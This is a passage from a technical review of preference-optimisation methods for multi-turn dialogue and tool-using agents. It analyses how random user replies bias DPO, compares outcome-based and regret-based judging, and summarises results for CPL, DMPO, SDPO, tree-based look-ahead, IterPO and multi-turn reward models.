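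The penalty can keep the policy away from unfamiliar responses, but it doesn't identify which of them are good. Online DPO gets that information by having a reward model or a judge compare new responses sampled from the policy. In the second outcome in the table at the start of this section, most of the policy's samples would be C, and comparing C with A would then show whether C should have a probability of 75%.

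Experiments that compare DPO with reinforcement learning often change several things at once, such as the loss, the reward model and the source of the responses, which may be one reason their results conflict. DPO beat PPO in the 2023 paper, but most of the later studies that Song and colleagues review favour online methods. Among these studies, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested several explanations for the advantage of online methods and concluded that sampling from the current policy is indispensable. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found that this sampling worked best with a contrastive loss like DPO's. Song and colleagues compare HyPO with PPO only indirectly. HyPO's win rate on the Reddit summaries is lower than the one another paper reports for PPO in a similar set-up.

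Online DPO outperformed ordinary DPO in Swamy and colleagues' comparison. Both versions used the same loss and the same human preferences, so this comparison better isolates the effect of where the responses come from. The 2026 results for PEPO and RDPO don't address this effect, since they mainly compare methods that learn from a fixed dataset.

HyPO gained 4 to 6 points over DPO without any new judgments. Swamy and colleagues found a gain of 10 to 12 points for RLHF, also with Pythia models and Reddit summaries. The two experiments used different judges and baselines, so the gains are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that part of the benefit of fresh samples comes from controlling the KL divergence and the rest from scoring the samples. Training DPO, HyPO and online DPO from the same checkpoint on the same pairs would test this directly.

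## Does the theory hold when someone else speaks between turns?

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues concluded that DPO could suit "more sequential optimization tasks, like multi-turn interactions or even multi-modal generation". They proposed using it on trees of conversations and on the complete trajectories of agents that browse the web before answering. But their token-level derivation assumes that the token the model generates determines the next state, and in these tasks the next state can also depend on a user's reply or a tool's output.

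The assumption still holds if the text so far determines the outside message. A code interpreter normally returns the same output whenever it runs the same program, so the model's choice of program fixes the next state, even if the model cannot predict the output. Users are less consistent, since one may answer a question in detail and another may ignore it. If the text so far doesn't reveal which kind of user is present, the reply is effectively random.

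The formal set-up of a multi-turn method can hide this distinction. For example, *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) describes the next state as a combination of the history, the model's action and "dynamic feedback" from the environment. But its transition function takes only the state and the action as inputs, so the theory covers only feedback that the state and action determine.

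### How luck enters the formula

Let s be the conversation up to one of the model's turns, a the message the model sends, and s′ the conversation after the reply. V(s′) is again the best attainable future score, and here it includes any reward for the reply itself. The model chooses a but not the reply, so sending a is worth r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], where E[ ] is the average over possible replies. The optimal policy's implicit reward for the message is therefore

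β log( π_opt(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s).

The only change from the token-level formula is that an average has replaced V(s′). But when we add up the messages of a conversation, the values in the middle no longer cancel. One turn adds the average, E[V(s′)], and the next subtracts the value that the conversation actually reached, V(s′). This leaves

sum of implicit rewards = return − V(prompt) + sum over replies of ( E[V(s′)] − V(s′) ).

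The last term measures bad luck. It is positive if the replies were worse than expected and negative if they were better. V(prompt) cancels between two conversations with the same prompt, but the luck term does not, because each conversation has its own replies.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) derive an equivalent formula in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. They conclude that the multi-turn DPO loss is valid only when the luck term is zero, as it is for most mathematical work with a code interpreter. By their analysis, the loss is biased for chats with a person or another language model. They also show that, with at least 90% probability, the luck term is no larger than 4 times the square root of the summed variances of V(s′). If all replies are equally unpredictable, this limit doubles when a conversation is four times as long.

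### An example with two openings

Suppose a user describes a problem vaguely. The model can answer at once, for a guaranteed return of 3, or ask a question. If it asks, there is a 40% chance that the user's reply is useful, in which case the model solves the problem and the return is 10. Otherwise the return is 0. The user's reply determines the model's last message, so the model's only choice is its first message. The reference policy gives each option probability 0.5, and β = 1.

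Asking returns 4 on average, 1 more than answering, so the optimal policy asks with probability σ(1), or 73%. V(prompt) = log(0.5e³ + 0.5e⁴) = 3.620.

| Conversation | Return | Expected value minus value reached | Sum of implicit rewards at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 3 | 0 | −0.620 |
| Question, useful reply | 10 | −6 | 0.380 |
| Question, useless reply | 0 | 4 | 0.380 |

Now let judges compare complete conversations according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the return as the score. A question with a useful reply beats the answer 99.9% of the time, and one with a useless reply beats it 4.7% of the time. Overall, asking wins

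0.4 × 0.999 + 0.6 × 0.047 = 42.8%

of the comparisons. DPO has only one implicit reward for both conversations that begin with the question, so it fits this average. The trained policy asks 43% of the time, less often than the reference policy, and its expected return falls from 3.50 to 3.43. The optimal policy's is 3.73. With β = 0.1 the gap becomes extreme: DPO asks 5% of the time, when the optimum is more than 99.99%.

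More data would not help, since 42.8% is the exact preference probability. The judges are also consistent, because the scores 3, 10 and 0 reproduce all their preferences. A separate reward model could learn these scores because its input includes the user's reply. Reinforcement learning with fresh replies, from real users or an accurate simulator, would then average 10 and 0 in the right proportions and produce the 73% policy. DPO and RLHF therefore no longer share an optimum, even with unlimited data and sufficiently expressive networks.

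The error arises because preference probabilities level off as the difference in returns grows. Beating the answer by 7 points wins hardly more comparisons than beating it by 4 would. The error shrinks when judges are less decisive. If every return were a tenth as large, asking would win 52.3% of comparisons, close to the 52.5% that corresponds to the true difference in averages.

DPO also learns nothing from some comparisons that judges would find easy. Suppose two conversations are identical until the user's final message, which is "that fixed it" in one and "it still crashes" in the other. The model's turns are the same, so the implicit rewards are equal and DPO predicts a preference of 50%. The pair contributes no gradient, because the terms for each token cancel. If the model speaks again after the user's replies diverge, its later messages may have different implicit rewards even if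 the wording is identical, since they follow different histories. But at the optimum, none of this difference is credit for the user's reply.

Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the luck term with a value network and using it as a margin in the loss. This works exactly in the example, where the implicit rewards of the two openings differ by 1, and subtracting the luck terms of −6 and 4 gives the true differences in return, 7 and −3. But DPO was supposed to remove components such as a value network, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary with reinforcement learning becomes less clear. Judges could instead compare averages over several replies. If they scored the question by its mean return over ten users, it would win 67% of comparisons, much closer to 73%.

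### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a bad decision with a good outcome. A judge who compares returns will prefer this to not buying a ticket. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the decision instead. In their model, the preference log-odds depend on regret, which is how much expected return each action gave up compared with the best available action:

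regret of a at s = V(s) − ( r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] ).

V here is the optimal value without a KL penalty. In the example, asking has a regret of 0 whatever the user replies, and answering has a regret of 1. A judge who follows the regret model prefers asking 73% of the time, and DPO then finds the optimal policy.

Apart from the KL penalty, negative regret is the same expression as the optimal policy's implicit reward for a message. The luck term was needed only to convert implicit rewards into returns, so it disappears if judges never considered returns.

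Knox and colleagues also show that comparing outcomes can fail to reveal which action is better if judges never make mistakes. Suppose a safe action yields 0, while a risky one yields either a prize or −10 with equal probability. A judge who never errs ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last. This ranking is the same whether the prize is 9, which makes the safe action better, or 11, which makes the risky one better. A judge who compares decisions instead of outcomes reveals the better action directly. With outcome comparisons, a reward model can recover the size of the prize only from how often judges choose the worse outcome, which is why the Bradley-Terry model's randomness matters so much in the comparison with RLHF above.

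The regret model, however, requires judges to recognise good decisions, so they need some idea of how the other party tends to respond. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return (the sum of rewards within the segment being judged) and regret, partly because judges may know less about the environment than the regret model assumes. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) uses the "bootstrapped return", which is the reward so far plus the value that the judge believes the final state to have. This accounts for the future of an unfinished conversation, but not for luck. Once a conversation is over, the final state has no future value, so the bootstrapped return is just the return.

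### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turn the regret model into a training method. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness, weighted by α. The optimal policy then satisfies α log π(a|s) = advantage of a at s, so the negative regret of a segment is the sum of these terms. Leaving out an optional discount for later steps, the loss for a pair is

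−log σ( α Σ log π(a|s) over the preferred segment − α Σ log π(a|s) over the rejected segment ).

Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited preferences from the regret model, CPL recovers the optimal policy whether or not the environment is random. If two segments differ only in their last action, fitting the judges' preference between them fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two actions. Such comparisons fix every ratio at that state, and the probabilities have to sum to 1, so only one policy fits. The argument does not use what happens after the action.

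Restoring the KL penalty turns log π(a|s) into log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ), which gives the DPO loss summed over several turns. Without a discount, this is the loss that Xiong and colleagues derive. The loss is therefore justified either if judges compare returns and the history determines the environment's replies, or if judges compare regret, however the environment replies.

The second justification is exact only if judges measure regret against the policy that is optimal under the KL-regularised objective. When a conversation has several decisions, the values involved depend on the developer's β and reference policy, which judges don't know. The mismatch may be minor when β is small, because these values then approach the ordinary ones if the reference policy can produce the best actions.

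Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. They cut the attempts of partly trained robots into 64-step segments and used a well-trained policy to generate regret-based preferences between them. They mainly compared CPL with P-IQL, which learns a reward function and then applies reinforcement learning to fixed data. CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks when policies had direct access to object positions and the dataset had 10,000 comparisons covering 20,000 segments. When the policies saw only camera images, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally on this dataset. CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

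These results show that CPL works when its assumption about the judges is true by construction. The results don't cover random replies, because Hejna and colleagues calculated the regret labels with a formula for deterministic environments. They also found that methods of estimating regret that should agree in theory gave different preferences in practice.

CPL had mixed results with real human preferences. The four datasets covered simulated walking and hopping, with 100 or 500 human comparisons each. CPL beat the best rival on one dataset (109 against 89), scored about the same as the best rival on another, and was behind on a third (72 against 79) and far behind on the fourth (48 against 77). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the single person who labelled the fourth dataset followed fixed rules rather than judging regret.

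A developer may treat judges' preferences as comparisons of returns when the judges actually follow the regret model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this mistake, and Hejna and colleagues prove that in the ideal case it is harmless for methods with a separate reward model. The reward model learns the advantage of each action, and maximising the total advantage leads to the same optimal policy as maximising the true reward. The example shows the opposite mistake, in which DPO in effect treated comparisons of returns as comparisons of regret and made the policy worse.

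### How do people judge?

To compare the two models on human judgments, Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each ordinary step cost a small amount that depended on the road. The participants then chose between pairs of short routes. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

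| Preference model | Average loss on held-out preferences |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted the participants' choices better than partial return did, although its loss of 0.57 is still high. That loss means it gave their choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. Among pairs with the same difference in earnings, people tended to choose the route that had improved the van's position more.

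This evidence is less useful for conversations than it looks. The van always went where the driver steered it, so participants never had to decide whether to discount luck. The experiment shows that people consider where an unfinished route is heading. Knox and colleagues point out that, in a deterministic environment, the two models make identical predictions for finished trajectories from the same start. For finished conversations, the models differ only if the replies are random, and the experiment did not include randomness.

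Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on the interface. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) supports this. When researchers used training or privileged information to steer people towards the regret model, the change in a segment's state value affected their choices independently of partial return. This effect was significantly weaker when they steered people towards partial return. A developer using DPO on conversations could therefore ask annotators whether the model's messages were sensible given the information available at the time, and tell them to ignore how the user happened to respond. This isn't possible if the preferences come from an automatic check of whether the task succeeded, because those labels depend on outcomes by definition.

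### Leaving out the other party's tokens

A recorded conversation is one long text, and it would be easy to apply the ordinary DPO loss to all of it after the prompt. Xiong and colleagues instead mask the other party's tokens. The model still reads them as context, but the loss sums log-probability ratios only over tokens that the model wrote. They justify this by the derivation above, and a simpler calculation leads to the same loss. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the model's probabilities for its own messages and the other party's probabilities for the replies. The second group is the same whether the trained policy or the reference policy is speaking, so it cancels from the ratio. (In the paper's printed loss, the chosen and rejected trajectories appear to be swapped.)

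Without masking, DPO treats the user's words as though the model could choose them. Theorem 1 then applies to the whole text, so some policy reproduces the judges' preferences, but it does so partly by predicting that users will give useful replies. In the example, this policy puts nearly all its probability on asking the question and receiving a useful reply, although real users give one only 40% of the time.

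The next table adds a case where the question has only a 1% chance of getting a useful reply. It assumes that judges compare returns and the reference policy predicts replies at their true frequencies.

| Chance of a useful reply | Average return of asking | How often the optimal policy asks | DPO with masking | DPO without masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 73% | 43% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 5% | 6% | 92% |

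In the second case, the unmasked policy asks 92% of the time and gets an average return of 0.1 from doing so, when it could have had 3. Masking removes this bias towards long shots, but not the error from judging outcomes. Masking also helps with a deterministic tool. A model can rarely predict a program's output with certainty, so without masking it could fit a preference pair by changing its predictions of the output instead of its choice of program.

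### Pairs that share a history

Suppose two conversations are the same up to the user's third message and then branch because the model sampled two different responses. V(shared history) replaces V(prompt) and cancels from the comparison, as does any luck in the shared messages. Only replies after the branch can bias the comparison. If judges compare just the two responses, before anyone replies, no luck is involved and the problem is ordinary DPO with a longer prompt. The judges then have to consider how the conversation is likely to continue, since a good question may have little value until the user answers it.

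When the histories differ, the starting values do not cancel. Suppose one user has an easy problem, with V = 9 at the start, and another has a nearly hopeless one, with V = 1. A mediocre conversation with the first user has a return of 8, and an excellent one with the second has a return of 2. A judge who compares returns prefers the mediocre conversation with log-odds of 6. If luck plays no part, the correct implicit rewards are −1 for the mediocre conversation and +1 for the excellent one, so DPO should predict log-odds of −2. Training on this pair would push the policy towards the mediocre messages and away from the excellent ones. A judge who compares regret would weigh −1 against +1 and choose the excellent conversation 88% of the time, so CPL can use pairs with different starts.

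The same mistake can occur with two conversations that began from one prompt if a developer trains only on their final responses. Those responses follow different user messages, and their starting values differ. The loss can compare returns only if it includes every message the model wrote after the conversations diverged.

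## How well do preference methods train dialogue and tool use over many turns?

Two conversations can differ in several of the model's messages, and a developer has to decide which of them the loss should cover. Let ρ_t be the implicit reward of the model's message at turn t, given everything said before. Most DPO-style methods for long tasks use a loss of the form

−log σ( Σ w_t ρ_t over the chosen conversation − Σ w_t ρ_t over the rejected one ).

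These methods differ in the weights w_t and in how they collect the pairs. Some give weight to a single message, some to a few consecutive turns, and some to the whole conversation.

### Single turns with longer prompts

The simplest approach puts the earlier messages in the prompt and compares two candidates for the next one. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Olmo 3 7B in *TURNWISE*. They took prompts from Olmo 3's training data and had GPT-4.1 generate up to seven related questions or paraphrases to precede each one. A stronger model then wrote the chosen response to the final prompt, and a weaker model wrote the rejected one. Some of the added data came instead from "self-talk", in which a language model plays the user.

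Their benchmark adds a history to single-turn instructions from AlpacaEval. GPT-4.1 judges the model's final response against a response to the bare instruction, written either by GPT-4 or by the model itself. When the model is compared with itself, a win rate below 50% means the history made it worse. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Training | Against GPT-4, with history | Against GPT-4, no history | Against itself | IFEval |
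|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.0 | 23.9 | 30.1 | 81.3 |
| SFT + 10,000 conversations | 24.1 | 25.1 | 42.9 | 76.7 |
| DPO, single-turn pairs | 37.4 | 42.8 | 35.0 | 82.6 |
| DPO + 10,000 conversations | 39.1 | 43.8 | 41.2 | 81.5 |
| DPO + 20,000 conversations, some self-talk | 43.4 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 82.8 |

Single-turn pairs produced most of DPO's improvement with a conversation history, from 10.0 to 37.4. Training on conversations then reduced the gap between the first two columns from 5.4 points to 1.3. SFT on conversations also helped, but it lowered scores for instruction following and general knowledge, which DPO left almost unchanged.

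Much stronger models show the same weakness. Graf and colleagues compared each of ten finished models with a history against the same model without one. Only Qwen 3 8B did better with the history, winning 53.2% of the comparisons. With the history, GPT-5 Chat won 40.2% and GPT-5.2 won 47.6%.

The benchmark covers only part of what a conversation requires. Every user question makes sense by itself, and GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies, so the tested model never has to plan ahead or recover from its own mistakes. In a negotiation or a debugging session, the result depends on a series of the model's own messages.

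### Whole trajectories

Xiong and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. At each turn the model writes reasoning and a program, and the interpreter returns the output. Every model turn has a weight of 1 in the loss. The label can come from checking the final answer, so nobody has to judge each step. Training alternates between generating trajectories with the current policy and fitting new pairs.

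On GSM8K, a Gemma 1.1 model with 7 billion parameters scored 77.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 83.9% after preference training. On the harder MATH set, its score rose from 46.1% to 51.2%. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters gained 2.2 points on GSM8K, reaching 86.3%, and 3.5 points on MATH, reaching 54.5%. These gains include the effect of fresh samples, so they don't isolate the effect of the loss.

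The interpreter makes this a favourable case for the theory, but the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model less well. Under that model, a trajectory with a correct answer (score 1) should beat one with an incorrect answer (score 0) in 73% of comparisons. An answer check makes it win every time, so the KL penalty can't hold DPO near the reference policy. Xiong and colleagues also point out that a trajectory can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

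Preferences between whole conversations may not fit any single score, for example when they form a cycle. MTPO, introduced by Shani and colleagues in 2024, addresses this case. Xiong and colleagues describe it as a method for multi-turn chat under general preferences that updates the policy by mirror descent, which changes a probability distribution gradually. MTPO trains the policy against itself, as in Nash learning from human feedback.

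Such a game also changes the goal from maximising average return to winning comparisons. In the earlier example, answering at once returns 3, while asking a question returns 10 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise. Asking has the higher average return, but it wins only 42.8% of comparisons with answering at once. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy therefore always answers at once. This is correct if the aim is to win comparisons, but not if the returns measure what users gain.

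### DMPO and length normalisation

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* proposes DMPO, which gives early turns more weight. Its derivation replaces the usual KL penalty with a penalty on the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy reaches each combination of history and message. Each turn's reward then contains the same constant, β log Z. A trajectory with more turns has more copies of this constant, so it doesn't cancel when the trajectories being compared have different lengths.

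DMPO removes it by dividing each trajectory's total reward by its discounted number of turns, 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1), where T is the number of turns and γ is a discount factor below 1. Each trajectory then contains exactly one copy. The resulting weight of turn t, counting from zero, is

w_t = (γ^t − γ^T) / (1 − γ^T).

For a trajectory with five turns, this gives:

| γ | First turn | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
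|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Approaching 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Normalising also means assuming that the judges compare average reward per turn. If γ is close to 1, a success worth 1 counts as about 0.33 at the end of three turns and about 0.1 at the end of ten.

The ordinary KL penalty doesn't need this correction when the history determines the replies. Each turn's normalising constant is a soft value, and these values cancel along a conversation of any length. If replies are random, the luck term remains, and dividing by the number of turns doesn't remove it.

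The formula for DMPO's optimum can also describe behaviour that no policy could produce. Suppose an agent first chooses A or B, each with a reference probability of 0.5, and then takes a second step that offers no choice. The step after A has a reward of 1, every other step has a reward of 0, β = 1 and γ approaches 1. According to the formula, choosing A makes up 17.5% of all steps and the step after A makes up 47.5%. But an agent takes the step after A exactly when it has chosen A, so the two shares must be equal.

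The loss nevertheless gives the right answer here. The average rewards per turn are 0.5 and 0, so the fitted implicit reward gap is 0.5, and the policy chooses A 62% of the time. Maximising DMPO's objective directly over real policies gives the same figure. In effect, the objective has a KL penalty that weakens from turn to turn, and the soft values cancel as before if all trajectories have the same length and the history determines the replies. The paper acknowledges that no loss is exact for dynamic environments in general.

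The experiments used a simulated shopping site (WebShop), elementary science tasks (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). The chosen trajectories came from experts, and the rejected ones were the fine-tuned model's own attempts. In the first experiment, many rejected attempts contained repeated actions or meaningless text. The scores are average rewards between 0 and 1, and "new" marks tasks unlike those in training.

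| Task | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Llama 2 7B, DMPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO scores higher in eight of ten comparisons, usually by a small margin. The test sets have between 134 and 241 tasks. On ALFWorld, where each task either succeeds or fails, a score near 0.5 has a sampling error of about 0.04, so the differences there could be due to chance.

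The best γ was small when the rejected trajectories were noisy and larger after the researchers removed the noisy ones. This fits their explanation that down-weighting later turns helps because much of the noise comes late. Down-weighting later turns would be the wrong choice for a task that usually fails at the last step.

### When one mistake decides the label

A conversation often fails because of a single message. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models problems in which the user either revealed the conditions one turn at a time or later corrected wrong initial conditions. They examined failures on problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when given all the information at once. Using GPT-4o, they traced roughly 70% to 90% of the wrong final answers to earlier responses, which either contained an error or misled the model later on.

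Suppose a rejected conversation has six messages from the model and the second contains the mistake. With equal weights, the DPO loss pushes down the probability of all six. Good messages before the mistake may also appear in chosen conversations, where the loss pushes their probability up. Messages after the mistake rarely get this upward push, because histories that contain the mistake occur mainly in rejected conversations. Training could therefore discourage sensible attempts to recover.

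An exact optimum would not have this problem. The best available message in a bad position loses no further value, so its implicit reward should be close to zero. But pairs of whole conversations don't determine how to divide the blame among messages, just as pairs of responses don't determine how to divide it among tokens.

Chen and colleagues directly train the model to recover from a flawed history. They keep that history fixed and apply GRPO to the final response. Part of the reward measures how probable the response is under the original model when that model is given all the correct information in one prompt. This requires a model that can already solve the problem in that form.

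### Segments

In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) narrow the comparison to the turns around a mistake. They trained agents for SOTOPIA, a simulation in which two characters with private goals interact in a scenario such as a negotiation. The benchmark scores a character from 0 to 10 on how well it achieves its goal and from −5 to 5 on how the interaction affects their relationship.

Their pipeline starts with conversations in which the agent's goal score was below 7:

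1. GPT-4o finds a message that was important for the goal and could have been better.
2. The agent continues five times from the history before that message, and the conversation with the best score becomes the chosen one if it beats the original.
3. GPT-4o selects the part of the chosen conversation that accounts for the better score. The loss compares it with an equally long segment of the original, giving each turn a weight of 1.

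The SDPO loss weights all turns equally. These weights follow from the ordinary KL penalty, which doesn't require segments of equal length. Ma and colleagues say that equal length makes the theory rigorous, because equal numbers of turns contain equal numbers of the constant β log Z. But their derivation uses the occupancy penalty from DMPO, which leads to weights that fall from turn to turn. The practical argument for segments is stronger. A shared history gives the other character less room to behave differently, and leaving out harmless turns removes noise.

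The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B playing against itself or GPT-4o. ETO applies the DPO loss to whole conversations sampled from the beginning.

| Method | Goal, self-play | Relationship, self-play | Goal, GPT-4o | Relationship, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert conversations | 7.81 | 3.05 | 7.53 | 2.78 |
| DPO on one message | 7.95 | 3.28 | 7.80 | 2.97 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 3.39 | 8.02 | 3.03 |
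| DMPO | 8.28 | 3.37 | 8.00 | 2.98 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 3.69 | 8.13 | 3.16 |

Comparing SDPO with DPO is the most informative, because DPO used the first differing message from the same pairs. Extending the loss over the segment raised the goal score by 0.61 in self-play and by 0.33 against GPT-4o. ETO and DMPO used different chosen conversations, so their results reflect differences in both the loss and the data. Further SFT on SDPO's chosen conversations barely changed the scores, which suggests that the contrast with the rejected segment matters.

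Self-play probably exaggerates the gains, because the trained model plays both characters. Each result comes from a single test run, although Ma and colleagues report that the scores are stable. SDPO also scored highest when used to train a Mistral model.

The pipeline's method for picking chosen conversations favours those that scored well by luck. If scores depended only on chance, the best of five new conversations would beat the original at least five times out of six, ignoring ties. Part of the training signal may therefore reflect a more cooperative partner.

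### Branches with simulated futures

When two candidate messages share a history, the developer can also simulate what happens after each and use the results to label the messages themselves. The loss then covers one turn, but the label depends on the simulated later turns. CollabLLM (2025) similarly scores a reply by its simulated effect on later turns.

*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) combines this with DPO to train a language model as a counsellor for motivational interviewing, a technique that helps people change habits such as smoking. At each decision, the model writes several responses. The system simulates the next few messages for each response, and an evaluator scores the branches. The best and worst responses form a preference pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1. The conversation then continues from the best response, so one simulated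 session yields many pairs.

Training started from Llama 2 7B and repeated data collection and DPO seven times, with either no look-ahead or a look-ahead of five simulated messages. GPT-3.5 played 96 patients and completed questionnaires about the sessions, with a combined score of up to about 5.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.453 | 0.740 |
| No look-ahead, best iteration (fourth) | 3.777 | 0.769 |
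| No look-ahead, last iteration | 3.565 | 0.828 |
| Look-ahead, best and last iteration | 3.982 | 0.414 |

Both methods improved on the original model. The difference between their best iterations could be due to chance (p = 0.08), although the part of the score that measures the relationship with the therapist improved significantly. The advantage looks larger at the last iteration because training without look-ahead had lost much of its earlier gain. With only one training run per method, that decline may not be typical.

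A preference label based on one simulated future is noisy. In the example with returns of 3, 10 and 0, the question wins in 40% of single simulations. DPO with β = 1 and an even reference policy would therefore train the model to ask 40% of the time, while the optimum is 73%. If the developer instead averages ten simulations, the question wins 62% of the comparisons and ties in another 21%.

The simulations also use the current policy to generate the model's later messages, so they measure a reply's value given how the model behaves now. Repeating the procedure matters because that value changes as the model learns. Asking a question, for example, has little value if the model doesn't use the answer, and more once it has learned to.

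### Regression on returns

If the developer has numerical returns, regression can avoid the error that random replies cause in DPO. REFUEL, a method from 2024, uses regression this way. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) describes REFUEL as a regression that needs a pair of simulated continuations from each state.

Suppose messages a and a′ follow the same history and their continuations have returns G and G′. A loss for regression on relative returns is

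( [ρ(a) − ρ(a′)] − [G − G′] )².

The loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward equals the average difference in return. In the example, asking beats answering by 7 with probability 40% and loses by 3 with probability 60%, so the average difference is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1. Matching that gap gives the optimal policy exactly. Luck makes each observation noisy, but the errors average out. A Bradley-Terry loss on the same outcomes doesn't recover the average difference.

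Collecting pairs of futures is difficult with real users, since nobody can send one person two different replies and observe both reactions. Jiang and colleagues remove this requirement with IterPO. It learns from conversations that have already taken place, in two steps:

1. Fit a model Q(s, a) that predicts the eventual return from the history s and the message a.
2. Use Q as the reward model in ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning.

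The developer then deploys the new policy, collects another batch of conversations and repeats both steps.

The method works because of the policy improvement theorem. Suppose that, after every history, the new policy's messages have at least as high an average Q as the old policy's. If the model uses the new policy for the first turn only, the average return can't fall. The same is true if it also switches at the second turn, and so on until it uses the new policy throughout. Users' replies can be random, since Q is an average over them, but users must keep behaving in roughly the same way between rounds.

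The guarantee assumes that Q is accurate. Suppose the current policy solves the problem in only half of the conversations where the user gives a useful reply. Asking the question is then worth 0.4 × 5 = 2, less than the 3 from answering at once. The first round of training teaches the model both to use the replies and to stop asking. Asking would now be worth 4, but the next batch can show this only if the model still asks sometimes. Jiang and colleagues recognise this coverage problem and suggest varying the model's style to explore more responses, though this complicates estimating Q.

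### Preference methods against reinforcement learning

The IterPO experiments include one of the few direct comparisons between a preference-style method and reinforcement learning over many turns. They used six negotiation games, with Qwen 2.5 7B playing both roles. Each method had four rounds of 400 conversations. The table shows average discounted returns on new scenarios. A deal loses 10% of its value with each turn, so the return depends on both how good the deal is and how quickly it is reached.

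| Game | Before training | KTO | PPO | Single-turn GRPO | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist price | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Campsite supplies | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job interview | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project alliance | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

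KTO beat PPO in all six games, and IterPO beat KTO in five. This doesn't show that preference methods are better than PPO in general, because PPO had to learn from the logged batches and normally benefits from generating new data throughout training.

KTO was also at a disadvantage against IterPO because it was trained only on whether the parties reached an agreement, while IterPO was trained on how good the deal was. In the Craigslist and alliance games, more than 95% of conversations ended in agreement after the first round, which left KTO with few failures to learn from. A fairer test would turn the same returns into preference pairs and include DPO.

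The DMPO paper contains an older comparison with PPO. With the noisy rejected trajectories removed, Llama 2 7B scored as follows.

| Task | SFT | PPO | ETO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.631 | 0.642 | 0.698 | 0.701 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.568 | 0.594 | 0.685 | 0.724 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 0.560 | 0.517 | 0.611 | 0.617 |

The PPO scores come from another paper, so the comparison doesn't control for differences in training. They are also an outdated measure of what reinforcement learning can do. Jiang and colleagues list later work that applies PPO and GRPO to whole trajectories in coding, web browsing and reasoning. In coding and web browsing, the model can interact with a real program as often as training requires, which removes one of the main reasons to prefer a fixed set of preference pairs. Training for conversation with people remains harder because every new sample needs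 another person or a convincing substitute.

### Reward models for conversations

Methods that sample new conversations often need a reward model to score them. Many datasets pair conversations that differ only in the last message, which gives a reward model little training signal about consistency over several turns. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) creates pairs that differ throughout the conversation.

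Gemini 1.5 Pro plays both the user and the assistant, starting from part of an existing conversation. In the chosen version, the assistant responds normally. In the rejected version, it first changes the user's latest request into a related but different one, then answers that. The user sees only the answer. After up to five such turns, the rejected conversation should be worse throughout.

Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. To test it, they had an assistant write two, four or eight candidates for each of its next three messages, and the reward model chose one each time. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those chosen by a reward model trained without the extra pairs, and the gap generally grew with the number of candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, which mainly tests single responses,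 rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, with the largest gain in reasoning, from 78.6% to 82.5%.

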